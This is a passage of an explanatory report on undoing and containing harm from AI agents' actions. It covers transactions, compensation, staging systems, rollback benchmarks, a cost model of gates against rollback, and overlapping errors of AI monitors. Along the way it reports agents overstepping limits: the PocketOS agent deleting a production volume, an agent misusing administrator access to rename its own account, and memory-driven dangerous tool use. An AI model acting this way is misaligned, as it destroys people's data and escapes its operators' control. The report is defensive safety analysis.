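Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues built, records which agent read which data. After an alert, it can trace a bad result back to a short list of possible sources and forward to everything the result influenced. However, agents don't always use everything they read. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock counts them all as used, so it may treat healthy work as contaminated.

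### Limiting the spread

Tracing is useful because blocking the source of a fault may come too late. In the smart-home test, blocking the faulty schedule after the 15-second alert still let 13 bad lamp commands through, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking every device command protected the lamp but also stopped an unrelated automation. Airlock blocked all the remaining bad lamp commands and let the automation continue.

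When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the schedule worked better than Airlock. It prevented every bad command and preserved all 45 correct answers to users, while Airlock preserved only nine. Airlock must also control every route by which agents exchange data or act. It relies on the alert to identify the source, so its success doesn't show that anyone would have noticed the fault.

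Contamination can outlast a run if agents store it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), an agent's memory system returned a revoked policy, and the agent used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. The agent logged its decision, and a second agent repeated it in 42 of those 62 cases while answering an ordinary question. Filtering out revoked material when the second agent read the log reduced the number of repeats to 13.

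*HarnessSafe* (2026) measures how far such a risk progresses before something contains it, using 328 cases in which the danger lies in something persistent, such as a reusable skill. Two systems can have nearly the same number of successful attacks but stop the others at different stages, which leaves different risks behind. The containment score also depends heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cautions that such a score shows only where the risk stopped progressing. The memory or skill that caused the problem may still be there for the next agent to use.

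## How much can be undone?

Noticing harm is most useful when somebody can still reverse it. Database engineers worked on ways to undo changes long before AI agents existed, because a program that crashes halfway through a bank transfer must not take money from one account without adding it to the other.

### Actions that nobody can reverse

In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) describes a *transaction* as a group of actions that either all take effect or leave no trace. He divides the actions into three classes. *Protected* actions, such as changes to a database record, must be reversible in case the transaction fails. *Unprotected* actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need reversing. *Real* actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wings, can't be undone. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, he gave drilling a hole in metal and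 firing a missile as further examples of real actions.

Gray counts committing a transaction as a real action too. After that, the only way to alter the transaction's effects is to run another one. For example, an employer that has underpaid someone pays the difference. Gray calls this a *compensating transaction* and traces the idea to bookkeeping. When accountants find an error, they mark it and add a new entry that offsets it. They never alter the original entry, so the books still show what happened.

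### One mistaken renewal

Suppose an agent has to renew a customer's subscription. It changes the customer's record, charges $1,200 to their card and sends an email confirming the renewal. Then someone notices that the agent has renewed the wrong customer, who has a similar name. The table shows what each kind of undo does about the mistake:

| Method | Customer's record | Card charge | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
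| Rollback to a state saved before the task | The old record returns | The charge stands | The customer still has it |
| Compensation | The company corrects it | The company refunds $1,200 | The company sends an apology |
| Staging, if a check finds the mistake in time | The draft change disappears | No charge takes place | No email leaves |

Rollback alone could make matters worse. The customer has paid, but the company's records no longer show a renewal, so the employee who takes the complaint may find no explanation for the charge. If the company restores its whole database instead of the one record, it also loses everything other people have entered since the backup. PocketOS had this problem when the only backup it could use was three months old.

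Compensation deals with all three effects but doesn't undo them. The refund may take days, and in the meantime the charge may cause another of the customer's payments to fail. An apology can't make the customer forget what was in the first email, which matters if that email contained someone else's personal details.

Staging prevents a mistake from having any effect, but only if somebody finds it before the release. If the email has to quote a receipt number from the card company, the charge must also go through before the agent can write the email. Staging can then hold back only the email, and a mistaken charge would need a refund.

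### Compensating step by step

A long task is hard to run as a single transaction because it holds parts of the database and delays shorter transactions that need them. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting such a task into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a *saga*. Other transactions can run between these smaller ones. If the saga fails partway through, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the completed ones, usually starting with the most recent.

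In the renewal task, the record change and the charge would each take effect immediately. If the company then cancelled the task, the system would refund the card and correct the record. But other people and programs could see the unfinished work in the meantime. A sales report run between the charge and the refund would count the $1,200 as income.

Each step that may need undoing needs its own compensating action, and that action can fail. For example, the customer may have closed the card account before the refund arrives. A conventional program performs the same few steps every time, so its programmers can prepare for such cases. An agent may choose a sequence that nobody anticipated, leaving a person or software to work out the compensating actions afterwards.

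### When a message may leave

Compensation and retries both depend on a record of what the system has done. Suppose the agent's software charges the card and then crashes before recording the charge. It restarts from its last saved state, in which the charge hasn't happened, and charges the card again.

Preventing this is called the *output-commit problem*. The usual rule is that no message should leave a system until the system can recover to a state that accounts for the message. The agent's software should therefore save a record that it is about to charge $1,200 for this renewal before it contacts the card company. *The Transactions Concept*, a set of study notes on Gray's paper, gives a similar rule for real actions. They should happen only after the transaction commits, and the device that performs them should keep a record of them and ignore repeated commands.

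The device's record is necessary because a saved note shows only what the software intended to do, not whether it happened. If the software crashes before the card company replies, the note doesn't show whether the charge went through. Trying again could charge the customer twice, while giving up could mean that the seller never gets paid. Trying again is safe only if the card company can recognise the repeated request.

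### GoEx: judging the result instead of the plan

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, proposed using undo to supervise language models. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than by reading the code that will produce it. GoEx is a program that carries out a model's actions and then lets the user keep or reverse them. It offers two kinds of undo:

- With *versioning*, GoEx keeps the old state. It leaves a database transaction open until the user decides, or tracks files with the version-control program Git. This reliably restores the old state, but other users of the database may have to wait while the transaction is open.
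- With *reversal*, GoEx carries out the action immediately and relies on an opposite action to undo it. Nobody has to wait, but a language model may have to write the opposite action, and it may get it wrong.

GoEx can test a proposed reversal on a small imitation of the database. However, the model generates both the reversal and the imitation, so the test may leave out the same facts the model overlooked when it wrote the reversal. For web services, GoEx records whether each reversal worked to avoid repeating a failure. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once, but a single mistake was enough to cause the harm at PocketOS. Developers who need more certainty can supply the reversals themselves and restrict the agent to actions that have one.

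Whether an action is reversible can depend on preparation. An agent may be unable to restore an email it deletes from Gmail, but GoEx, the system Patil and colleagues propose, could save a copy first. They accept that an email can't be reliably recalled once it is sent. For such actions they propose limiting the possible damage, for example by letting an agent read emails but not send them. Their paper is a design proposal and doesn't measure how often the reversals work.

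### Cordon: releasing effects together

The Cordon system stages an agent's effects, holding them back until a check has passed. It keeps file changes in a private copy of the workspace, which Chen and colleagues call *shadow state*. The agent sees its changes there, while the real files stay as they were. Messages and web requests go into an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each change or message came from.

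Cordon then checks the changes, messages and permissions together, and either releases or discards them. In the earlier example of an agent that copied an API key into a message to its team's chat channel, the message would still be in the outbox at this point. Cordon could trace the message back through the agent's summary to the log that contained the key.

To test this, Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each contained a hazard. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Defences modelled on existing methods, such as permission gates and output filters, stopped 14 and detected another five after the damage was done. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a hazard its designers hadn't anticipated. In one workflow, a clean-up command tried to delete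 more files than the rules allowed, but a limit on the number of deletions wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a single important database.

When the user approved every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds with Cordon, including the wait for approvals, and 25.6 seconds without it, an increase of 23%. Excluding the wait, tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it. Chen and colleagues attribute this reduction to stopping long unsafe runs early, so harmless tasks might not benefit as much. Cordon didn't reduce the agent's success on samples from two ordinary benchmarks. The agent completed 90.0% of the τ-bench tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and all of the Terminal-Bench tasks either way.

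They also tested rollback on five scripted failures, three times each. Cordon discarded the failed changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences in the files, because Git ignores untracked files, and the task couldn't continue in any trial. Adding a command that removes untracked files let the task continue in 12 of 15 trials, and the remaining failures involved changed file permissions. Cordon's undo is fast partly because it does much of the work in advance. Including the failed step and the check afterwards, Cordon took 179 milliseconds, compared with about 100 to 111 for the Git methods.

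Cordon's guarantees cover only what it can control. Once an email has left the outbox, Cordon can only keep records that help someone compensate for it. It also can't roll back changes made by a tool whose effects it can't observe, so it either blocks such a tool or records that the action was outside its protection. After a crash, it resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

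### Rewinding the agent along with its files

When someone restores an agent's files, the agent may still remember the discarded work as if it had happened. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the agent's context (the conversation, plans and tool results it is working from) together with its files. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point and write a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files and context to that point and adds the note.

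In one task used to test AgentRewind, an agent had to repair a program for astronomical images and build a catalogue without altering six test files that were malformed on purpose. In one run without AgentRewind, the agent used the wrong setting, and the catalogue tool replaced the malformed files with valid ones. The agent later made new malformed files, but they differed from the originals, so it failed the task. Another version of the agent started from scratch after each failure, which restored the original files but discarded the finished repairs. It failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, returned to the moment before it ran the tool, and finished the task with its repairs intact.

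Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 long engineering tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. With GPT-5.4, the success rate was 62.2% for an agent that simply continued, 78.0% for one that restarted from scratch with notes on earlier failures, and 87.8% for one that used AgentRewind. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the rates were 33.7%, 43.1% and 51.2%. The gain from AgentRewind was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

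Removing parts of the system showed that a partial rewind can be worse than none. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| What returns to the earlier point | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.2% |
| Agent's context, with a note, but not the files | 43.9% |
| Files, but not the agent's context | 65.9% |
| Both, without a note | 51.2% |
| Both, with a note | 87.8% |

If only the agent's context is restored to an earlier point, it won't include later changes that are still in the files. If the files are restored too, but without a note about the mistake, the agent can make it again.

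The note can also mislead the agent. Suppose an agent in a simulated house finds a key in a drawer and then returns to a point before it opened the drawer. "The key is in the drawer" is useful, but "I have the key" is now false. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, separate these kinds of information. The memory in their system contains the goal, facts about the environment, a history of past attempts and the reasons for the latest failure, but never the agent's current situation. Across three benchmarks, their method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points.

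The AgentRewind results measure success at tasks, which is only indirect evidence about undoing harm. The benchmark also showed the agent which requirement it had failed after each failed submission, whereas real users may not notice a mistake so quickly. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. Emails, payments and changes to outside services remain, but the agent no longer has any record of them.

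### Paying twice

An agent that is rolled back after making a payment may make the same payment again, because its restored context shows an unpaid bill while the payment company has a record of the payment. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that current rollback systems allow this.

The same confusion can arise without a rollback if the payment succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. The agent sees an error and has to decide whether to try again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in this situation on 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. Each trial paired a normal run with one in which the agent never received the confirmation of a completed action. This separated agents that couldn't recover from agents that couldn't do the task in the first place.

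Over 2,880 pairs, agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In those pairs, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time, meaning they finished the task without duplicate or missing effects. That figure is an average across three methods. In the first, *naive retry*, the agent's software repeats a failed call up to three times, which produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of trials. The second used *idempotency keys*, labels that let a server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The third kept a log on the agent's side, but did little better than naive retry because the agent couldn't tell from the log whether the server had completed the action.

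The main study used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Sah and colleagues then repeated it with two newer ones, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2:

| Result | Small Llama models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the normal run | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| Recovered with naive retry | 42.8% | 21.5% |
| Recovered with idempotency keys | 53.5% | 33.2% |
| Caused duplicates with naive retry | 53.3% | 58.4% |

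The newer models recovered even less often, so a better model doesn't seem to solve the problem. This makes sense because the error message doesn't show whether the action went through, and automatic retries run before anyone has checked.

Idempotency keys helped so little because a key has no effect on a server that ignores it. Only three of the 12 tasks used a server that checked the keys, and in the main study the agents recovered every time on those three. In three others, repeating the action did no harm, for example because the database rejected a second attempt at the same change. The remaining six had no protection, and trials with a key still produced a duplicate every time on five of them and 45% of the time on the sixth.

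When the researchers made all 12 servers check the keys, the newer models' recovery rate rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates. The improvement from keys with the original servers was not statistically significant, since the results came from only 12 tasks. The much larger improvement when every server checked the keys is good evidence that the servers were the main obstacle.

Even then, somebody has to create the keys correctly. UndoBench computes each key from the task, the tool and the details of the request. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes each retry afresh, so the details may differ from the original request. If the model changes "Subscription renewal" to "Annual renewal" in a payment's description, the key could change and the server would charge the card again. Conversely, if a customer wants two identical payments in one task, both get the same key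 and the server ignores the second. A safer design would assign a key to each intended payment and save it before sending the first request.

### Failures before, during and after a change

The best response to a failure also depends on when it happens. When the connection failed before the server had changed anything, naive retry let the newer models recover 78.4% of the time, and it created no duplicates in any pair whose normal run had succeeded. Retrying is the right response in that case, but the agent may see much the same error after the action has succeeded.

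Failures in the middle of a change were the hardest to recover from. Sah and colleagues tested these on four tasks in which a single operation makes several changes. Naive retry, idempotency keys and the agent-side log never led to a recovery. A method they added later, which checks whether the action has taken effect before retrying, recovered 25.9% of the time, and all of those recoveries came from one task. On the Git task, the interrupted command left behind a lock file that blocked further commands, and nothing removed it. When the change was complete and only the confirmation was missing, checking first recovered 75.0% of the time on the same four tasks, compared with 43.1% for naive retry.

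UndoBench caused a failure in every faulty run, so its figures don't show how often confirmations go missing in practice. It also doesn't test failures during compensation, such as a lost confirmation for a refund. An agent that retries in that case could refund the customer twice.

### When other work depends on the mistake

A mistake becomes harder to undo as people rely on it. If the wrong renewal stays in the database for a month, it may appear in a sales report, raise an employee's commission and lead a manager to order more stock, and restoring the customer's record won't correct any of these.

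Gray describes an early proposal to keep a full history of every value and a list of the transactions that had used it. After a correction, the system could update everything that depended on the error. According to Gray, the bookkeeping and expected slowness discouraged most people who considered the idea, and another researcher showed that the dependency information grows exponentially. Airlock, which traces data between agents, keeps a similar record on a smaller scale.

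The mistake may also be in the agent's plan. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of teams of agents, most of which were trying to answer research questions. They judged that restoring the agents' own state to the point before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again after being restored. Somebody or something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. A language model labelled the runs, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

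One of the runs they describe also shows why restoring the agent alone isn't enough. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking Turner up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Rewinding the agent's memory would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

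### Two deletions at one host

Whether a deletion is recoverable can depend on the level at which it happens. PocketOS's agent deleted a whole storage volume through Railway's API, and Railway restored it. Soon afterwards another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A command inside the customer's database had deleted its main *schema*, a named group of tables, along with the bookings, customer details and financial records of an active business. The post doesn't mention an AI agent.

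The customer pointed out that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data from copies it kept for disasters. According to the reply marked as the solution on the forum, those safeguards cover deletions made through Railway's own systems. In this case the volume still existed, and the database was working normally and had carried out a valid command from its user. Railway couldn't reverse individual commands unless the customer had made backups. docrocket-mad had copied the database's files before any restart and was trying to reconstruct the data from its change log.

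The two businesses suffered similar damage, but only PocketOS's deletion was of a kind that Railway had prepared to undo. Railway's 48-hour delay for volume deletions wouldn't have helped docrocket-mad either, because nobody had asked Railway to delete a volume. A customer who had read about the PocketOS recovery could easily have expected more protection than Railway provided.

An extra copy of the data helps only if the action that damages the original can't also damage the copy. Gray calculates that if a disk fails about once a year and takes an hour to replace, two disks with identical contents should both be down at the same time only about once in 3,000 years, though a more realistic analysis gives 800 years. But a mistaken deletion reaches both disks at once, because the system keeps them identical. Gray reports that operator errors brought a system down about once a year, and errors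 in application programs did so several times a year. PocketOS's ordinary backups had a similar weakness because they were stored in the volume that was deleted. A backup needs to be stored where the agent can't reach it and to date from before the mistake.

### How common is rollback?

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27 of them, about 6%, included any way to roll back decisions based on that information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the stored information became corrupted, or what resources it required. The searches looked for work on rollback and related topics, so the low figure probably isn't due to a failure to look. Ding and colleagues caution that their collection isn't exhaustive.

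The 27 works also cover three different abilities: correcting an agent's stored information, compensating for a partly finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues note that the last is even rarer. It also requires preparation when the agent acts. For example, if an agent pays an invoice because of a false supplier record in its memory, a company that later discovers the false record can find the payment only if the two were linked when the agent paid.

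## Which response suits which action?

A gate lets some harmful actions through, and a system that undoes harm afterwards fails to detect some of it and can't reverse all of what it detects. To compare the two, let p again be the share of actions that are harmful, and let L be the loss from a harmful action that nobody stops or reverses. With no protection, the average loss is pL per action.

A gate costs c to run on each action. It misses a share m of the harmful actions and blocks a share f of the harmless ones, and each needless block costs B. Its average loss is

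gate = c + pmL + (1 − p)fB

The other approach lets every action run. Monitoring and saved copies cost k per action. The company notices a share d of the harmful actions in time and spends R on each restoration, which recovers a share r of the loss. The average loss is

detection and rollback = k + p[(1 − dr)L + dR]

### A worked example

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and causes a loss of 10,000, so p = 0.001 and L = 10,000. Suppose also that the gate has the error rates Anthropic found for auto mode on real actions, m = 0.17 and f = 0.004. The other values are only illustrative: B = 5, c = 0.01, k = 0.05, d = 0.9, r = 0.95 and R = 100.

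Without protection, the average loss is 10 per action. The gate reduces it to 1.73, and detection and rollback reduce it to 1.59. These are too close to tell which is better, because the uncertainty in auto mode's miss rate alone puts the gate's loss anywhere between 0.97 and 3.00.

Using both works much better, because a harmful action then has to get past the gate before anyone needs to notice and undo it. If the two systems fail independently of each other, the average loss is

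c + k + (1 − p)fB + pm[(1 − dr)L + dR] = 0.34

Neither system costs much to run here. The gate would be worth its cost even if only one action in 277,000 did this much harm. For an action that can do almost no harm, such as listing the files in a folder, having no protection is cheaper.

### Missed harm and unrecovered harm

Running costs and needless blocks make up only 0.03 of the gate's loss, and running costs and restorations make up only 0.14 of the loss with rollback. The choice therefore depends mainly on the share of harm that the gate lets through (m, here 17%) and the share that remains after rollback (1 − dr, here 14.5%). With the smaller losses included, the gate is the better single choice if m is below 15.6%.

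Because d and r multiply, rollback works well only if both are high. A company that can restore everything but notices only half the harm in time still bears half the loss.

The next table changes only m and r. An r of 0.1 might describe a sent message, since an apology or correction recovers little. An m of 0.6 is plausible for a gate that has no access to the state the harm depends on.

| Kind of action | Gate | Rollback | Both | Block everything |
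|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible danger, recoverable (m = 0.17, r = 0.95) | 1.73 | 1.59 | 0.34 | 5.00 |
| Visible danger, hard to recover (m = 0.17, r = 0.1) | 1.73 | 9.24 | 1.64 | 5.00 |
| Hidden danger, recoverable (m = 0.6, r = 0.95) | 6.03 | 1.59 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Hidden danger, hard to recover (m = 0.6, r = 0.1) | 6.03 | 9.24 | 5.59 | 5.00 |

For messages with visible dangers, the gate accounts for nearly all of the reduction in harm, and adding rollback reduces harm by only another 0.09. Rollback accounts for most of the reduction when actions are recoverable and their dangers are hidden, though even a poor gate still helps.

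In the last row, blocking everything costs the least, even though 999 of every 1,000 blocked actions are harmless. This result depends on each block costing little. If each block cost 50, blocking everything would cost about 50 per action, five times as much as having no protection. A company in that position would do better to change m or r, for example by reading the state first or delaying the effect.

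### When both systems miss the same harm

The figure of 0.34 holds only if monitoring notices 90% of the harmful actions the gate misses, the same share as for harmful actions in general. It may notice fewer, because an action the gate misses may also be harder for the monitor to notice.

Out of 100 harmful actions, the gate misses 17 and the monitor misses 10. At worst, all 10 are among the 17, and the average loss with both systems would be 1.12 instead of 0.34. That is still lower than with either system alone.

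However, recovery can fail for the same reason as the gate. At PocketOS, the backups were inside the volume. A reviewer couldn't have seen this from the request, and it meant that deleting the volume also made the backups unavailable. If nothing that gets past the gate is recoverable, the company loses 1.80 per action with both systems, slightly more than with the gate alone, because it pays for monitoring that never helps.

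If language models serve as both the gate and the monitor, their errors are likely to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. Using more accurate models for both roles could therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining errors overlap more.

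Using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge at grading work against a list of criteria. The two types tended to make the same errors, so combining them helped little. Some of these may not have been real errors, since the human graders also disagreed with each other. Grading is also a different task from spotting a dangerous command, so the result may not carry over.

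As with the judges that read the record and the state, a company can't reliably find the errors the two systems share from their verdicts alone. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a consistent shared error produces no contradiction to notice.

Giving the monitor different evidence is probably more useful than giving it a different model. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 68 contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the problem in 70 of the 95 runs, but nobody reran the tasks with such a judge to test this.

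### Where a forecast enters

A forecast gives the gate more information. In the formula, it lowers m, raises c and may raise f. Suppose a trial run lowers m from 0.6 to 0.17. Without rollback, this saves 4.30 per action, before the cost of the trial. If rollback recovers 95% of the loss, the saving is only 0.66, because the company could have undone most of the harm from the extra misses. If rollback recovers 10%, the saving is 3.95. A trial run that costs 1 would therefore be worthwhile before sending a message but not before making a change that is easy to reverse.

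A forecast can also help to choose the response. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, a system for repairing failing online services. It simulates how far a proposed repair would reach and calculates

rollback confidence = 1 − (reach ÷ largest reach) × (1 − r)

Here r is a score for how easily someone can undo that type of action, such as 0.90 for returning to an earlier configuration and 0.10 for a restart. GuardedAct carries out the repair if its confidence is high enough and otherwise sends it to a person.

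The "largest reach" in this formula is the largest among the repairs considered in the same incident, so a repair's confidence depends on which others are considered. A restart that is the only candidate gets a confidence of 0.10. If the system also considers a repair with ten times the reach, the restart's confidence rises to 0.91, although the restart is no safer. A fixed scale would avoid this. The scores for r also can't reflect hidden facts about a particular system, because they describe types of action.

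*CASEL* tested the wider idea of matching the check to the action. Its simulated agents worked through tasks of 20 actions each. Of these actions, 58% only read information, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. Each action could run directly or after one of three checks. A quick verification left 42% of errors in place, a sandbox trial left 15%, and human approval left 4%. Sandboxes were available only for reversible changes, and approval only for irreversible ones with serious consequences.

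*CASEL* compared several rules using the same amount of computation. When the rule was to check the actions most likely to be wrong, serious harm occurred in 14.75% of tasks. Choosing the check with the lowest expected loss, including any remaining harm, reduced this to 7.02%. Ranking actions by probability of error multiplied by consequence did slightly better, at 5.82%, but people had to approve 12.6% of actions instead of 8.7%.

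When the simulated system could only use quick verification, serious harm rose to 15.53%. The paper attributes this increase to checks no longer being matched to how reversible an action is. But this version also lost the two strongest checks, so the comparison can't show whether poorer matching or weaker checks caused the increase. Capping the total risk of a task also made the results worse, because once an agent had used up its allowance, the system spent effort on low-risk actions. All these results depend on assumed error rates for the checks. When the checks were half as effective as assumed, serious harm occurred in 21.0% of tasks under the expected-cost rule.

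### How many actions are irreversible?

If nearly all actions were reversible, a company could rely mainly on rollback and save its strictest gates for the few exceptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer.

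Claude classified these calls using only the context that came with each one, without seeing the systems they acted on, and Anthropic couldn't reliably link separate requests into sessions. Judging each call separately can miss irreversible harm that two calls cause together. For example, an agent might delete a file that has a backup and later delete the backup. The first deletion is reversible when it happens, and the second looks like removing a spare copy, but together they destroy the data.

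The missing state can also cause overestimates. A deletion may look permanent when the provider has another copy, and some of the sampled calls were probably tests with no real effect. The 0.8% figure could therefore be too high, though the omission of combined effects is a good reason to suspect it is too low.

The share of tasks with an irreversible step must be higher than the share of calls that are irreversible, because one task can involve many calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make the share of tasks lower. Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to reverse. Agents that handle sales or payments might have a very different share of irreversible calls.

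*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts tools instead of calls. It sorts 536 tools from 20 services into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible", and labels 115 (21.5%) irreversible. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because agents may use the tools that read files far more often than the ones that publish or destroy something. The labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 ratings matched the draft, 67 were more severe and six were less severe.

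A tool's name is not enough to determine r. In their experiments, they closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. The same action was therefore reversible in some conditions and not in others. The browsers' settings differed, so the results don't show which browser is safest.

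Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when someone else edits a file after the agent. Restoring the saved file removed the agent's change but also erased the other person's work, even when the two edits were in different paragraphs. A merge that removed only the agent's change preserved the later work. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In the formula, r can therefore fall as other people keep working, and the loss from a careless restoration can far exceed R.

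Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their gate to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs, and it would have required approval 1,904 times. A simpler gate that only distinguished reading from writing would have required it 1,895 times.

### Releasing an action gradually

A company can limit irreversible harm by applying an action to a few people first. Software engineers do this with *canary* releases. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's financial regulator, gives the example of sending 10% of users' traffic to a new version of a program while the rest still goes to the old one. The company increases the share as it gains confidence.

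Suppose an agent has to email 10,000 customers about a price change. It sends the message to 100 of them and waits for complaints before continuing. If the message is wrong and someone notices, 9,900 customers never receive it. Nobody can recall the first 100 messages, but the company has avoided 99% of the harm. With a first group that is a share s of the total, the share of harm that remains on average is

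1 − d[1 − s(1 − r)]

With s = 0.01 and the earlier value of r = 0.1 for messages, the average loss falls from 9.24 to 1.22.

This assumes that the company still notices 90% of mistakes from the first group's experience, which is realistic only for mistakes that affect most recipients. If a mistake affects one customer in 1,000, a group of 100 has only a 9.5% chance of including anyone affected. In a group of 1,000 the chance is 63%, but ten times as many people receive the faulty message. Releasing in several stages is a reasonable compromise, as long as the company leaves enough time between stages for problems to appear.

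Many actions have no useful small version. Deleting 1% of a database can't show whether it is safe to delete all of it, since the company might need the rest. A small release also can't reveal a problem that appears only at full scale, such as an overload that continues because of retries.

### The value of waiting

When an action can't be split, the company may still be able to postpone it. Arrow and Fisher analysed this problem for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that preserves a valley can still build a dam if it later learns that the dam would be worth more, but if it builds the dam first, it can't get the valley back. Keeping both options open therefore has an advantage that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

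Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old archive, which would save 600 in storage costs. There is a 10% chance that somebody still needs it, in which case deleting it would cost 5,000. The expected gain from deleting it now is 600 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 100, so deletion seems worthwhile.

Waiting a month would reduce the saving by 50, but suppose the company will know by then whether anyone needs the archive. There is a 90% chance that nobody does, in which case the company can delete it and save 550. Otherwise it keeps the archive and saves nothing. The expected gain from waiting is 0.9 × 550 = 495, almost five times the gain from deleting now.

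Waiting is valuable only if the company learns something. If it knows no more after a month, the expected gain from deleting the archive at that point is only 550 − 500 = 50. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision, and lists the opportunity to learn as a necessary condition for it.

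Economists measure the benefit in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they are related. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if the company waits, which in this example is 495 − 50 = 445. The other measure, from Dixit and Pindyck's work on investment, is the net value of waiting compared with deciding now, or 495 − 100 = 395. The second figure shows whether to wait, because it already includes the loss from the delay.

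Railway's 48-hour delay for deletions creates an option of this kind. The delay has little downside, but it helps a customer only if someone discovers the mistake within two days. A notification identifying the volume due for deletion would therefore make the delay more useful. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If an agent holds back a repair while a failing disk destroys data, the company can't recover that data by approving the repair later.

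### Evidence from software changes

Companies have reviewed changes to their own software for decades, often through a *change advisory board*, a committee that approves changes before staff make them. The FCA analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes led to an incident, compared with 3.8% of those the firms classed as major, even though major changes usually received more scrutiny. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year.

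The boards may still have been useful. Major changes are more complicated, and they might have failed even more often without review. A board may also improve a proposal without rejecting it, or discourage people from submitting bad ones. Firms with longer-established management arrangements had fewer incidents, which suggests that some forms of control help.

In *Streamlining change approval*, DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, reports no evidence that formal approval by outsiders was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find that such approval slowed teams down. Teams then released larger batches of changes less often, and larger batches are riskier. The FCA also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. Both findings are correlations, and well-run teams may simply be more likely to work in small steps.

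DORA still recommends review, but by colleagues during development, along with automated tests and close monitoring. It objects to outside boards partly because people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. A gate that checks a command without information about the system it will affect has much the same problem.

These findings apply best to agents that change code or settings, because a company can usually monitor such changes and return to the previous version, so d and r in the formula are both high. They provide little evidence about agents that send messages or make payments. The warning about large batches could apply to agents more widely. If every call needs approval, users have a reason to combine calls into a long script and approve it all at once. A long script gives the reviewer more to understand and does more damage if it is wrong. An automatic gate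 that decides in seconds would put less pressure on users to combine calls than a weekly committee meeting.

### Evidence from medicine

Drug regulators examine far more evidence than any agent's gate does, yet they still discover many risks after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. New safety problems led to official action on 71 of them (32%). The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

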